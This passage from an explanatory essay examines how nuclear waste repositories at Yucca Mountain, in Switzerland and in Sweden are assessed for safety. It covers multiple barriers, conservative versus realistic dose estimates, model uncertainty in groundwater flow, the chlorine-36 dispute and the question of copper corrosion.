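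Nagra's later results support the second objection. Its analysts found that a canister with a copper shell, designed to last 100,000 years instead of 10,000, lowered the peak dose from spent fuel by only about 10 percent. Under a rule that rewarded long-lived canisters, Nagra might have paid for the copper and gotten little reduction in peak dose.

The commission admitted that both objections had merit but kept the numbers. To address the first, it used a draft of the environmental agency's standard to work out what barrier performance would help to satisfy it. To address the second, it allowed itself to change the numbers for a particular site. For example, if a developer first removed the caesium-137 and strontium-90 that produce most of the early heat, even the 300-year minimum need not apply.

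The commission kept the minimums mainly because it thought an overall limit alone could not convey how confident it would need to be before granting a licence. It saw its job as more than fitting values into a model to reach a "bottom line". Because each barrier's performance was uncertain, the engineered barriers and the rock had to compensate for doubts about each other. The minimum containment period, for example, meant that regulators did not have to rely on the least trustworthy part of the model. Heat from fresh waste makes it much harder to calculate how substances move through the surrounding rock, but that calculation matters much less if the packages stay intact while the waste is hot.

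In 1992 Congress changed the legal basis for Yucca Mountain by requiring a standard for the site that limited the dose to an individual. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001) contains the resulting rule, 10 CFR 63, which set a limit of 0.15 mSv a year and had no separate numerical standards for parts of the system. The commission wanted to focus on results and on whatever mattered most to risk. It left the 1983 criteria in place for other repositories.

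The principle of multiple barriers remained, but in a different form. eCFR's *§ 63.113 Performance objectives for the geologic repository after permanent closure* requires a repository at Yucca Mountain to have both natural and engineered barriers, and the engineered barriers must work with the natural ones to keep doses within the limit. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 63.115 Requirements for multiple barriers*, the developer must identify the important barriers, describe how well each can isolate waste, allowing for uncertainty, and give the technical basis for that description.

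This gave the developer the flexibility that critics had asked for in 1983, and it removed the risk of rejecting a good design because one part missed its numerical requirement. But the technical basis for each barrier has to be consistent with the one for the performance assessment, so a regulator who suspects that the assessment is wrong can't treat the barrier descriptions as independent evidence. The 1983 rule required a canister to last 300 years regardless of what the model predicted about the rock.

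### Removing barriers from the calculation

Analysts can find out what each barrier contributes by deleting it from the model and recalculating the dose. The team studying Yucca Mountain for the US Department of Energy did this systematically and called it neutralisation. In their design, waste packages lie in tunnels above the water table, under drip shields that divert water falling from the roof. Dennis Richardson, who managed the project's safety strategy, presented preliminary results to the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal agency that reviews the department's work on nuclear waste. The board's *Summer 2000 Board Meeting* (2000) is the transcript.

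- With a hole in every waste package from the start, but working drip shields, the dose came to about 1 mSv a year.
- Without either the packages or the drip shields, it was a little above 1 mSv. Richardson estimated that the rest of the system was still reducing the potential dose about a billionfold.
- Without the metal tubes around the fuel, the dose rose by a factor of between five and seven. Much of the increase came from a change in the chemistry inside the packages.

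Richardson said that removing any one barrier did not push the dose above 1 mSv a year, and thought this a good result. That dose is lower than what people receive from natural sources, but nearly seven times the limit that regulators adopted the following year. The comparison is loose because the limit was to apply to the first 10,000 years, and the team also looked much further ahead. It is unclear how strictly to judge such a result, since the calculation describes a repository that nobody expects to build. Nagra's what-if cases all stayed below the ordinary limit, but Nagra never removed its most important barrier.

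Richardson warned that removing one barrier at a time can mislead. If two barriers back each other up, removing either changes the dose only slightly, so an analyst might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both can change the dose enormously. He compared this to the Pennsylvania coal mines his family had run, where miners left pillars of coal to hold up the roof. After a mine closed, other people pulled down pillars for the easy coal, sometimes wrongly judging that the remaining ones would hold. The team therefore planned dozens of calculations, removing barriers singly and in combination.

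What the team meant by removing a barrier also mattered. Jared Cohon, the board's chair, objected that the analysts had not taken the waste packages away but had put a hole of 100 square centimetres in each. Larry Rickertson, a colleague of Richardson's, replied that most of the substances dissolve so little that a larger hole would give the same answer. He called it an artificial calculation, meant to reveal how the system works. He added that the dose peak from the same exercise a year earlier had been around 10 mSv, and that refinements to the model had lowered it. The apparent strength of the remaining barriers had therefore improved by up to a factor of ten in a year because of changes to the model, with no change to the mountain.

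Pessimistic assumptions can make this kind of test misleading. Richardson's team had assumed that dissolved substances diffuse fairly easily through the material on the tunnel floor beneath the packages, although there was published evidence that diffusion almost stops when such material is nearly dry. When the team used a much lower diffusion rate, the floor and the drip shields together held back nearly everything from the leaking packages until the first shields failed. The cautious assumption would have been harmless in a bound on the dose, but here it hid a backup that might really exist, and so may have exaggerated how heavily the system depended on the waste packages. Richardson wanted independent experiments before relying on this backup.

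### When one cause breaks several barriers

The value of a second barrier depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose two barriers each have a 1 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from an event that destroys both. That event alone has a probability of one in 1,000, so the chance of losing both barriers is more than ten times higher, although each is as reliable as before. Adding a third barrier that the same event would also destroy hardly helps.

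For this reason, one comment that the commission quoted in the Federal Register called for "multiple, independent mechanisms" of slowing releases. The Yucca Mountain rule in the eCFR also lets the commission consider how diverse the barriers are when it judges the repository's resilience. Neither text gives a way to measure diversity, so assessing it remains a matter of judgement.

At Yucca Mountain, the most important shared cause of failure was volcanic activity. Molten rock entering the tunnels could damage waste packages and drip shields together, and Richardson's team based its safety case partly on how many it would destroy. Paul Craig, a member of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, noted at the same meeting that volcanic activity produced the only dose in the project's calculations for the first 10,000 years. The packages and shields were durable enough against ordinary corrosion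 that it added no dose in that period.

The Swiss barriers share weaknesses too. Nagra chose bentonite partly because its properties resemble those of the surrounding clay, so a process that harms one might also harm the other. The underground chemistry is a more obvious link, because the oxygen-free water that protects the fuel also keeps many metals from dissolving or moving. If oxidising conditions spread through the tunnels, several protections would weaken at once.

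In one what-if case, Nagra's analysts assumed that oxidising conditions spread through all the material around the spent fuel. They increased the dissolution rate of the fuel and its tubes tenfold and changed the solubility and sorption of the affected substances to match. The peak dose was 0.00019 mSv, the same as with the faster dissolution alone. The changes in solubility and sorption made no difference to the peak because they do not affect iodine, which dominates it. But the analysts assumed that the oxidising conditions would stop at the edge of the rock, so the Opalinus Clay still held back the metals.

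Their fracture cases have a similar limit. The analysts let the fracture carry substances quickly out of the clay, but left the canisters and the chemistry around them unchanged. A real fracture that brought in more water might also change the chemistry or shorten the canisters' lives. The combined case does include short-lived canisters and poor chemistry, but it assumes faster flow through intact clay instead of a fracture. Nagra would answer that the clay seals its own fractures, and the geological evidence for that is strong. Still, these calculations are more informative about the loss of one function than about an event that removes several.

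A borehole is the clearest example of a shared cause, because a drill could pass through the rock, the bentonite and a canister in one operation. Extra layers of clay or steel would do little to prevent this. *Considerations of Future Human Actions for a Deep Geological Repository in Switzerland* (Wuest, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nagra dealt with this risk at Nördlich Lägern. Nagra relies first on making a strike unlikely, since the site has no significant natural resources at or below the repository's depth and the canisters are small targets. It then calculates the effects of a strike at various times between 100 and 50,000 years after closure, and includes an escape route for radioactive substances that it considers implausible in such clay-rich rock. The calculated doses to people in the region stay below the Swiss limit for such events. The calculations leave out the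 drilling crew, whom the Swiss rules don't require Nagra to consider.

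## The case for realistic estimates with their full uncertainty

Overstating the dose did Nagra little harm, because even its overstated results were far below the Swiss limit. The opposing view had its strongest supporters around the Yucca Mountain project in Nevada, including members of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board and researchers working for the electricity industry. They wanted the Department of Energy, the developer, to calculate what would probably happen and to show the whole range of what might happen, including the good outcomes. Federal rules partly supported this view.

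### Reasonable expectation

The Environmental Protection Agency's rule setting the dose standard for Yucca Mountain, 40 CFR 197, uses "reasonable expectation" as its standard of proof. *Occupational Risk Consequences of the Department of Energy's Approach to Repository Design* (2008), a critique of the department's licence application by the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, quotes the definition in section 197.14. The standard requires "less than absolute proof because absolute proof is impossible to attain". Assessors must allow for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections, and they can't leave out an important quantity just because it is hard to measure precisely. They must also examine "the full range of defensible and reasonable parameter distributions", not only extreme situations and values. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would decide on the licence,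 has the same test in its own rule, at 10 CFR 63.304.

A parameter distribution is the range of values that analysts give an uncertain quantity in a probabilistic calculation. Suppose measurements suggest that between 1 and 10 millimetres of water seep through the rock each year, most probably about 3. An analyst who wants a bound would use 10, whereas one applying the reasonable expectation test would use the whole range.

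The environmental agency explained its preference in 2005, when it proposed changes to the rule. It feared that overly conservative assumptions would push the analysis towards extreme situations that might be highly improbable, and distract from the questions that had to be answered to understand the repository. It wanted regulators to decide with a full view of the uncertainties, and concluded that "realistic analyses are preferred over conservative and bounding assumptions, to the extent practical".

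The last four words, and the word "only" in the rule, allowed for the other side's view. The commission accepted that the department could use conservative estimates to show that it met the limit. Its review guidance also permitted conservative assumptions that simplified the analysis or avoided the need to collect data, as long as the department justified them.

### What the Energy Department assumed

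The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board held a session on this question in November 2005, transcribed in *Board Meeting* (2005). Abe Van Luik, the department's senior policy adviser on performance assessment, said that the basic principle was not to underestimate the dose, and he called the approach "cautious, but reasonable".

Robert Andrews, who worked for the department's contractor, described what this meant in practice. The repository would lie in dry, fractured volcanic rock about 300 metres above the water table. Whatever escaped would have to move down through the fractures and then travel with the groundwater to people living 18 kilometres away. Andrews gave several examples of cautious assumptions along this route:

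- Once a waste package had a hole and had cooled below the boiling point of water, a thin film of water always covered the waste. The steel inside used up none of this water as it rusted.
- Substances moving down a fracture can diffuse into the solid rock on either side, which delays them greatly. When researchers sent tracers through about 30 metres of rock, the model matched their measurements only if the contact area between fractures and rock was 45 times larger than the team had assumed. The team kept the smaller area.
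- Technetium, one of the main contributors to the dose, hardly sticks to rock when the groundwater contains oxygen. Where the water contains very little, it could stick some 10,000 times more strongly. Tests in some wells near the repository pointed to such water, but the team assumed oxygen-rich water everywhere.

In each case the team had some evidence for a more favourable assumption, but did not think it was enough to defend that assumption in a licence application. If the team had counted on low-oxygen groundwater, it would also have had to deal with the commission's earlier question about what would happen if the chemistry later changed and released the technetium that had built up on the rock.

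John Garrick, the board's chair, thought the department was using probability inconsistently. He argued that if there was evidence of low-oxygen water in some places, the analysts should give that possibility a probability and include it. He thought the main advantage of a probabilistic calculation was that it let "the supporting evidence speak". He expected that treating every conservative assumption this way would give quite a different result.

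As a rough illustration, suppose experts put the chance of low-oxygen water along the route at 50 percent, and that such water would keep technetium from ever reaching anyone. Counting this possibility would only halve the average technetium dose, because the technetium would still have a 50 percent chance of getting through. With four independent possibilities like this, each enough to stop the technetium, the average would fall sixteenfold. Cautious assumptions that may each distort the average very little could therefore distort it greatly when a dozen are combined.

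Andrews replied that the department could ask five or ten experts about the groundwater. Some would probably expect low-oxygen water along the whole route, and others would see no evidence that the technetium would ever meet it. The resulting range would be interesting, but the department would have to defend each alternative in its licence application, and it didn't have the data. The best argument for bounding is that a realistic distribution requires knowledge that may not exist, and a range made from disagreement among experts can look more scientific than it is.

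But a fixed pessimistic value also involves judgement, because it in effect gives the favourable possibility a probability of zero. A regulator can accept that judgement without agreeing on the true probability, as long as it errs on the safe side. This advantage is small where experts have good data and still use the extreme value, and in those cases Garrick's complaint is fair.

### How large is the margin?

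Andrew Kadak, a nuclear engineer on the board, thought the two sides were misunderstanding each other. He wanted to know the combined effect of the department's conservative assumptions, and was not asking it to eliminate them.

Kadak compared this with the licensing of nuclear reactors. Analysts use cautious methods to show that the fuel would stay below a limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 °C) after a large pipe broke. They can also make a best estimate, which might be 1,600 or 1,800 degrees. The cautious result satisfies the rule, and the best estimate shows how comfortable people can be with the margin. When Kadak asked Andrews to guess whether the Yucca Mountain model overstated the dose by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, Andrews declined to speculate.

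Less than three years later the department had a partial answer. At the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Spring Board Meeting* (2008 transcript), Cliff Hansen of Sandia National Laboratories presented what he called a performance margin analysis. His team replaced some conservative parts of the model behind the licence application, choosing parts that might affect the dose and for which they had some basis for an alternative. The table gives the changes with the most noticeable effects.

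| Part of the model | Licence calculation | Margin analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover stress at which the packages' outer metal can start to crack | 90 to 105 percent of the stress that permanently deforms it | 100 to 105 percent |
| Low-oxygen groundwater | ignored | a zone of uncertain size where technetium and neptunium stick strongly |
| Diffusion from fractures into solid rock | values from laboratory samples | increased to match field tests |
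| Colloids, tiny particles that can carry plutonium | all have the same properties | properties vary, which generally slows the plutonium |

The average dose over the first 10,000 years fell by about a factor of ten, and the average dose at a million years fell by a factor of two or three. Hansen put the average doses in the earlier period on the order of 0.0001 to 0.001 mSv a year, far below the 0.15 mSv limit for that period, so the changes did not affect whether the repository met that limit.

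The gain was smaller at a million years because most of the dose then came from volcanic activity, and Hansen's team had not changed the estimates of how often molten rock would enter the tunnels or how many packages it would damage. The team also kept the long-term corrosion rate and the assumption that all the carbon-14 dissolved in water. Hansen considered that assumption highly conservative, but the team had no good basis for a better model. The factor of ten therefore reflects only the conservatism that the team knew how to remove.

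Garrick asked whether anyone had done the opposite study and looked for places where the model might understate the dose. Peter Swift, also of Sandia, said that the team didn't believe there were any significant ones, and would have removed them if there had been. The team may have been right, but it had only studied where the model might overstate the dose. An estimate of the margin needs both studies, since an optimistic assumption elsewhere in the model could offset part of the factor of ten.

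The replacement models also had weaknesses. One of their more "realistic" assumptions was a low-oxygen zone, which puzzled Thure Cerling, a geochemist on the board. On the maps, water left the repository with oxygen in it, lost the oxygen in that zone, and regained it further on. Cerling didn't know how groundwater could do that, and he had already raised the point in 2005. David Sassani of Sandia admitted that he had no robust answer, and said that this was why the zone was in the margin analysis and not in the main calculation.

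The uncertainty around the average hardly changed either. Kadak noticed that the results seemed more uncertain for the first 10,000 years than for a million years, and found this hard to accept. Hansen explained that the early spread came mostly from uncertainty about when the metal would crack, and the later spread from uncertainty about the corrosion rate. When Kadak asked whether this implied precision at a million years, Hansen said he hoped not. The spread in a probabilistic calculation reflects only the uncertainties that analysts put into it, so a narrow spread doesn't prove that the result is well known.

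### Which parts matter, and which design is better

George Hornberger, who opened the 2005 session for the board, worried that conservative assumptions hide the performance scientists expect, and so confuse judgements about what is important. In the licence calculation, for example, earthquakes and volcanic activity contributed nearly all of the average dose in the first 10,000 years. When Hansen's team narrowed the range for the cracking stress in the margin analysis, the earthquake contribution fell sharply and volcanic activity dominated.

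Someone relying on the first result might have strengthened the packages against earthquakes. Others at the meeting had suggested that better engineering could reduce this risk, but Hansen replied that much of it probably came from a very conservative treatment of the department's existing design. A programme could therefore spend a great deal of money reducing a risk that came mostly from its own modelling assumptions.

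EPRI argued that this had already happened with the drip shields, the titanium covers over the waste packages. It thought the department had overestimated how much water would enter the tunnels, how much rock would fall and how fast the packages would corrode, while giving no credit to the metal tubes around the fuel. Each of these assumptions makes a drip shield look more useful, so a comparison of the repository with and without the shields would favour them even if they did little.

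The earthquake estimates were the clearest case. For shaking expected only once in a million years, the department's hazard study gave a peak acceleration of three times gravity and a peak ground speed of 400 centimetres per second. Both exceeded anything instruments had recorded. EPRI estimated 0.7 to 1 times gravity and 70 to 160 centimetres per second. An expert panel convened by the US Geological Survey had also concluded that the study overstated the hazard from rare earthquakes. The department had agreed with the review board that such extreme motions might be physically impossible, and had begun to revise its estimates.

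Using its lower figures, EPRI calculated that without any shields, repeated earthquakes over a million years would make 64 waste packages fail. Of these, 46 were among the 2,734 packages that would end up under more than ten metres of fallen rock.

Stacking cautious values makes the distortion worse. The UK nuclear industry's guide *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (Safety Case Forum, 2015) gives the example of a release into the air. If an analyst uses values ten times worse than the best estimate for each of the amount of material, the share released and the effect of cleaning the air, the calculated dose is a thousand times the best estimate. If each value has a 5 percent chance of being exceeded and they are independent, the chance of exceeding all three is only one in 8,000, so an analyst who wanted a one-in-twenty precaution may end up with far more without noticing.

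Defenders of bounding reply that analysts can find out what matters without rewriting the licence calculation, by changing one assumption at a time in separate studies. Andrews said the department already did this for parts of the system and sometimes for the final dose. Defenders also argue that a regulator deciding on a licence needs to know whether the dose could exceed the limit, and that an upper bound is more useful for this than an average. Van Luik distinguished calculations made for insight from those made to show compliance. He liked EPRI's more realistic assessment and used it as a rough benchmark, but pointed out that EPRI did not have to defend it in a public hearing.

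The second answer is strong for a yes-or-no decision but weak for choosing between designs. Howard Arnold, another board member, said the department seemed to be working backwards. In his experience, engineers first designed something to do a job, then made the cautious calculations for a licence. Van Luik replied that the department was seeking permission for a system that nobody had built, and would have to reassess it as it learned more. His reply explains why the licence calculation was cautious, but it isn't a reason to use that calculation to decide whether to buy thousands of drip shields.

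### When caution harms workers

EPRI's main complaint was that overcautious assumptions lead to injuries to real people, because each additional piece of equipment requires mining, manufacturing, transport and installation. The department would be protecting hypothetical people in the distant future by endangering workers alive today. EPRI cites critics who call this an "unacknowledged transfer of risk".

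EPRI gave its most detailed figures for the waste canisters. The department planned to use canisters holding 21 fuel assemblies from one common type of reactor or 44 from the other. Power companies already owned canisters that held 1.14 to 1.55 times as many, and EPRI's calculations suggested that canisters of about that size could go into the repository safely. Using smaller canisters requires more loading, journeys and tunnel.

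EPRI added up the extra radiation doses to all the workers involved and measured the total in person-sieverts. If a thousand workers each receive 1 mSv, their collective dose is one person-sievert. The smaller canisters would add about 20 person-sieverts at reactor sites, 12 during transport, 7 in handling at Yucca Mountain and 1.6 in digging extra tunnels, or roughly 41 in all. EPRI also expected the loading and digging to cause about 37 additional recordable injuries, but fewer than 0.1 deaths from accidents.

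EPRI used the combined dose only as a tally and declined to link such low individual exposures to particular health effects. At the rate Nagra used, 0.05 deaths per sievert, 41 person-sieverts would correspond to about two deaths from radiation. That is a small number for a project of this size, but the benefit is also small, because the department's average dose for the most exposed future resident over the first 10,000 years was already a small fraction of the 0.15 mSv limit.

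Some of EPRI's results depend heavily on its own assumptions. Its high estimate is about 7 person-sieverts for opening canisters that power companies had already filled and disposing of the empties, if workers had to move the fuel into the department's type. The department's baseline is less than 1, because the department expected to receive 307 such canisters and EPRI allowed for 2,375. EPRI also represents an industry that owned the fuel and the larger canisters and wanted the repository to open soon. Canister size is a design choice that depends on much more than how cautiously someone calculates the dose.

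The dose calculation led more directly to the drip shields. Frank Kendorski, a mining consultant for the State of Nevada, told the board in 2005 that the project would need 12,500 of them, weighing about four tonnes each. They would require between 38,000 and 50,000 tonnes of titanium, and the upper figure is about two and a half times what the United States used in a year. Remotely controlled machines would have to install the shields in hot, dusty and radioactive tunnels at least 50 years after the first waste went in.

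The shields may still be worth keeping because they guard against errors in the realistic estimate. EPRI's argument for leaving them out relies on its view of how slowly the packages corrode. Garrick had said at the 2005 meeting that corrosion was still very much an open question. If EPRI was wrong about corrosion, a repository without shields would lack a backup that nobody could add after closure. Workers' risks are also easier to see and reduce, through shielding, training and limits on individual doses. These points don't justify any particular piece of equipment, but they mean that nobody can settle the matter by comparing a known harm to workers with the average future dose from a disputed model.

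The British guide makes this point about workers at nuclear facilities in general. An overcautious accident analysis may require more inspections and maintenance, which give workers a real dose of radiation to prevent an accident that was less likely or less serious than the analysis suggested. A needlessly complicated safety case can also delay the dismantling of an old facility, leaving the hazard in place for longer. The guide concludes that too much conservatism, like too little, "can be the enemy of safety".

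However, the Safety Case Forum did not recommend best estimates everywhere. In its guide, it warns of thresholds beyond which an accident changes character. For example, if a radioactive liquid might be active enough to heat itself, an analyst who uses its average activity could miss a series of possible accidents. For the main accident analysis, the Forum advises making the overall result conservative without making every input conservative. Analysts should also state which inputs are cautious and which are optimistic, much as Nagra did in its bias audit.

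### Combining the two

The Yucca Mountain assessment already combined random sampling for some quantities with fixed bounds for others. Van Luik told the board that specialists from several countries, meeting at the Nuclear Energy Agency, considered such mixtures inevitable. They wanted any mixture to err on the side of caution, but warned reviewers that this obscures the uncertainty.

Mixing pessimistic and realistic inputs can mislead because the output still looks like a probability distribution. When analysts fix some inputs at pessimistic values and sample the rest, the average dose is neither the dose they expect nor a strict upper bound. The British guide points out that mixing cautious and realistic elements in a probabilistic analysis can misrepresent where the largest risks are. Van Luik mentioned a further hazard he called "risk dilution", in which very wide ranges can lower the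 calculated risk.

Keeping two calculations side by side avoids some of this confusion. In 2008 the department used the cautious model to show compliance and documented the margin analysis in an appendix. Reactor licensing works in a similar way, and Nagra did much the same in 2002 with its Reference Case and random runs.

Programmes can also replace their bounds gradually. Van Luik told the board that the department had recently re-examined six of its conservative assumptions. The evidence was good enough to relax four, and the department kept the other two.

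## The objection that a bound is only as good as its model

The dispute over cautious versus realistic estimates was mainly about which values to put into a model. Some critics distrust both kinds of calculation, because the model itself may leave out something important.

### What a bound takes for granted

To calculate a bound, analysts look for the inputs, among all those they allow, that give the highest dose. Call that dose *B*. Suppose that another set of inputs, *x*, describes the real repository as well as the model can, and that the model gives a dose *M*(*x*) for it. *M*(*x*) cannot be higher than *B*. But the real dose differs from *M*(*x*) by an error, *e*, which comes from everything that the model leaves out or misrepresents. The real dose is *M*(*x*) + *e*, so it stays below *B* only if

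*e* ≤ *B* − *M*(*x*)

More pessimistic inputs make the right-hand side larger, provided that they really do raise the calculated dose, but they do nothing to limit *e*.

Nobody can measure *e* over the period that matters. The hydrologists Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft argued in 1992 that observations can show a groundwater model to be wrong but can never validate it. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued more broadly in 1994 that natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect them, and that several different models can fit the same measurements. A model that matches 30 years of data may therefore lack a process that starts only when the canisters have corroded or the climate has changed.

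This argument does not show that any particular bound is wrong. It applies even more strongly to best estimates, which have less margin to absorb an error. The peak dose from spent fuel in Nagra's Reference Case was about 2,000 times below the Swiss limit, so an omitted process would have to raise the dose about 2,000-fold to reach the limit. An error that large seems unlikely, but the clay produces much of the margin, and a process that let radioactive substances bypass the clay could remove it. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how often scientists discover errors that large.

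### Water at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain is a good case for examining this objection because scientists estimated the flow of water through it many times over more than 20 years. The repository would have been in dry rock, well above the water table. If hardly any water seeped down, there would be little to corrode the packages or carry the waste away.

Tyler (2020), in *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal?*, recounts how estimates of the downward flow changed. One early study put it at between 0.003 and 0.02 millimetres a year. In 1984, Montazer and Wilson, writing for the US Geological Survey, gave a best estimate of 0.5 millimetres and a range from almost zero to 4.5. About 150 millimetres of rain and snow fell on the mountain each year, and they expected nearly all of it to run off or evaporate. Nobody had measured infiltration at the site directly.

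Sinnock, Lin and Brannen (1987) built on this picture in *Preliminary bounds on the expected postclosure performance of the Yucca Mountain Repository*. They calculated that with so little flow, water would probably take more than 10,000 years to reach the water table and might take more than 100,000, far longer than regulators required. The packages would probably release less than a millionth of the remaining waste each year. These are claims about what is probable, so they are weaker than the word "bounds" in the title suggests.

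The estimates then rose. By 2001, USGS researchers had modelled an average of between 5 and 10 millimetres a year, with up to 250 in a few places with thin soil. A separate method based on chloride in the rock gave up to about 15. Bodvarsson (2003), in *Water Flow in the Unsaturated Zone at Yucca Mountain*, gave about 5 millimetres for the present climate. The modelled present-day averages are 10 to 20 times the best estimate of 1984 and lie above the top of its range. Later researchers calculated an average of up to 41 millimetres for a future that includes wetter glacial periods.

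Hydrologists also revised the route they thought the water took, and this mattered more. In the 1984 estimate, water moved through the tiny pores of the rock. By the mid-1990s, hydrologists recognised that the pores could not carry the larger flow, so much of the water had to travel through fractures.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that water fills 10 percent of the rock's volume and has to travel 300 metres from the repository to the water table. A flow of 0.5 millimetres a year then moves the water in the pores down by 5 millimetres a year, and the journey takes 60,000 years. Ten times the flow cuts that to 6,000 years. But if the same larger flow runs through fractures that hold water in only 0.1 percent of the rock's volume, the water moves 5 metres a year and arrives after 60 years. The old model, in which water moves through the pores, could give 60 years only with a flow of 500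 millimetres a year, which no analyst could defend because it is about three times the rain and snow that falls on the mountain each year.

Hydrologists had considered fractures, however. In their 1984 report, Montazer and Wilson cited tunnels about 45 kilometres from Yucca Mountain where water had passed through fractures in unsaturated volcanic rock within 0.8 to 6 years, although the solid rock there was full of water. They also warned that a model treating fractured rock as a uniform porous material could predict that fracture flow would begin much later than it really would. They knew about the process but gave it too little weight, and a thorough list of everything that might happen at Yucca Mountain would have included it.

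### The dispute over chlorine-36

Chlorine-36 is a radioactive form of chlorine that occurs naturally in small amounts. American nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s produced far more of it from the salt in seawater, and rain carried it across the northern hemisphere. If rock deep underground contains this "bomb-pulse" chlorine, some water must have reached it from the surface within about 50 years.

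Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory sampled the Yucca Mountain test tunnel at 52 places, some at 200-metre intervals and others at faults, fractures and similar features. Most samples pointed to travel times of more than a few thousand years, but the team found bomb-pulse chlorine at a few fractured or faulted places.

The State of Nevada opposed the repository and took the result as grounds for disqualifying the site. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *tainted rocks found*, a state hydrologist said the Department of Energy's guidelines could rule out the mountain if groundwater crossed it in less than 1,000 years.

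Other laboratories then tried to reproduce the finding. *Chlorine-36 Validation Studies at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Paces, Neymark and colleagues, 2003) described a USGS-led attempt that used salt washed out of crushed rock. According to Tyler, USGS and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did not confirm the bomb-pulse values in one fault zone, while new measurements at Los Alamos on samples from elsewhere in the tunnels agreed with the original values. A third study, from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Ciedziel's *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon* (2006), investigated the conflict and reported difficulties with the analysis itself. Research ended that year because the money ran out. Tyler points out that someone could truthfully write either that the later work failed to confirm widespread fast paths or that it confirmed that fast paths exist.

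The finding contradicts any bound that puts the fastest water's travel time at thousands of years. It does not show that most of the water moves quickly, and the Los Alamos measurements suggest that most of it doesn't. Water from some faulted zones also contained tritium, another product of bomb tests, so the case for some fast flow does not rest only on the disputed chlorine evidence. Most later models of the site included fast paths, which was a sensible way to proceed without settling the dispute, but analysts still had few field observations of how much water those paths carried.

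### What the revision did to the dose

In *Milestones for Selection, Characterization, and Analysis of the Performance of a Repository*, a history of the project, Rechard (2014) shows how much the mid-1980s assessment depended on the flow of water through the rock. If the flow was less than 1 millimetre a year, nothing escaped within 10,000 years. Above 1 millimetre, water ran through the fractures and carried out plutonium. The later estimates were all above 1 millimetre, so the original argument for the rock as a barrier failed.

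The department responded by relying more on metal barriers. The early assessments had assumed that every package would fail within about 1,000 years, but later designs used a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy and added the titanium drip shields. The models also changed, as the table shows.

| Assessment | Highest calculated dose (mSv a year) | Distance from the repository | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
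| 1995 | 0.3 | 5 km | packages fail at different times |
| 1998 | 0.4 | 20 km | flow through both pores and fractures; dripping into tunnels |
| 2000 | 4.9 | 20 km | drip shields; deliberately conservative models |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 | 18 km | some of the conservatism removed |
| 2008 | 0.02 | 18 km | damage from earthquakes; new inner canister for the fuel |

Because so much changed at once, nobody can determine the effect of the extra water from these figures. The calculated dose did not rise steadily with the estimated flow, and the final value was one-fiftieth of the 1 mSv limit that regulators had by then set for the period after 10,000 years. The results of 2000 and 2001–2002 would have exceeded that limit.

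A supporter of the project could fairly say that the system tolerated a large mistake about one of its barriers, but it did so partly because engineers redesigned it afterwards. The new safety argument relied on a model of how the alloy corrodes over hundreds of thousands of years, and the sceptics' objection applies to that model too. *How Safe is Yucca Mountain?* (Cochran, 2008), a critique from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, complained that under a 10,000-year limit a sufficiently durable canister would make any site licensable, however bad its geology.

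The infiltration estimate behind the 2008 licence application was not secure either. In 2005, the department abandoned the USGS model after questions about the quality assurance of its data. Sandia National Laboratories built a replacement that left out much of the local data and used soil properties from Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington State. The new model generally gave more infiltration than the earlier ones, and the analysts adjusted it statistically until it agreed better with them. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board thought the general approach sound but found no strong technical basis for the adjustment. The closer agreement came from the adjustment, so it is not independent evidence for either model.

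### Copper in oxygen-free water

In Sweden, the dispute is over whether a chemical reaction happens at all. SKB plans to bury spent fuel at Forsmark in canisters with copper walls five centimetres thick, surrounded by bentonite. The granite there contains fractures that can carry water, so the Swedish design depends on its canisters much more than the Swiss one does.

According to standard chemistry, copper hardly reacts with pure, oxygen-free water. Gunnar Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and other researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm disagreed. They kept copper in such water and detected hydrogen, which they took as evidence that the metal was reacting. Other laboratories repeated the experiments and got conflicting results.

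SKB rejected this interpretation, but it worked out what would happen if the researchers were right. The reaction produces hydrogen and, by the researchers' account, stops once enough has built up. In the repository, it could continue only as fast as hydrogen escaped through the surrounding bentonite. As a rough illustration, suppose the reaction stops when hydrogen reaches a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, and the gas has to diffuse through about 35 centimetres of wet clay. With typical values for how hydrogen dissolves and diffuses, less than a millimetre of copper would corrode in a million years.

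This reply is strong because it makes the safety argument largely independent of the disputed chemistry, but it depends on the bentonite staying in place and covers only this one reaction. In January 2018, Sweden's Land and Environment Court advised the government not to permit the repository unless SKB could show that it would be safe despite the uncertainties about the copper. The court was also concerned about sulphide in the groundwater, which can attack copper locally, and about hydrogen making the metal brittle. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommended approving the same application. SKB supplied more evidence, and the government approved the repository in January 2022.

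The court disagreed with the radiation authority about how much doubt an applicant has to remove, which no calculation can settle. The court did not find that the canisters would fail.

Wallace (2025) says in *Rock solid?*, a scientific literature review written for Greenpeace Switzerland, that disputes about how fast copper corrodes remain unresolved. She also argues that the barriers are less independent than disposal organisations assume. For example, gas from corroding metal could damage the bentonite and the rock, and bentonite altered by heat, microbes or water from cement might no longer protect the canisters. This matters for SKB's reply, because an analyst who bounds corrosion by assuming intact clay has to show separately that the clay stays intact.

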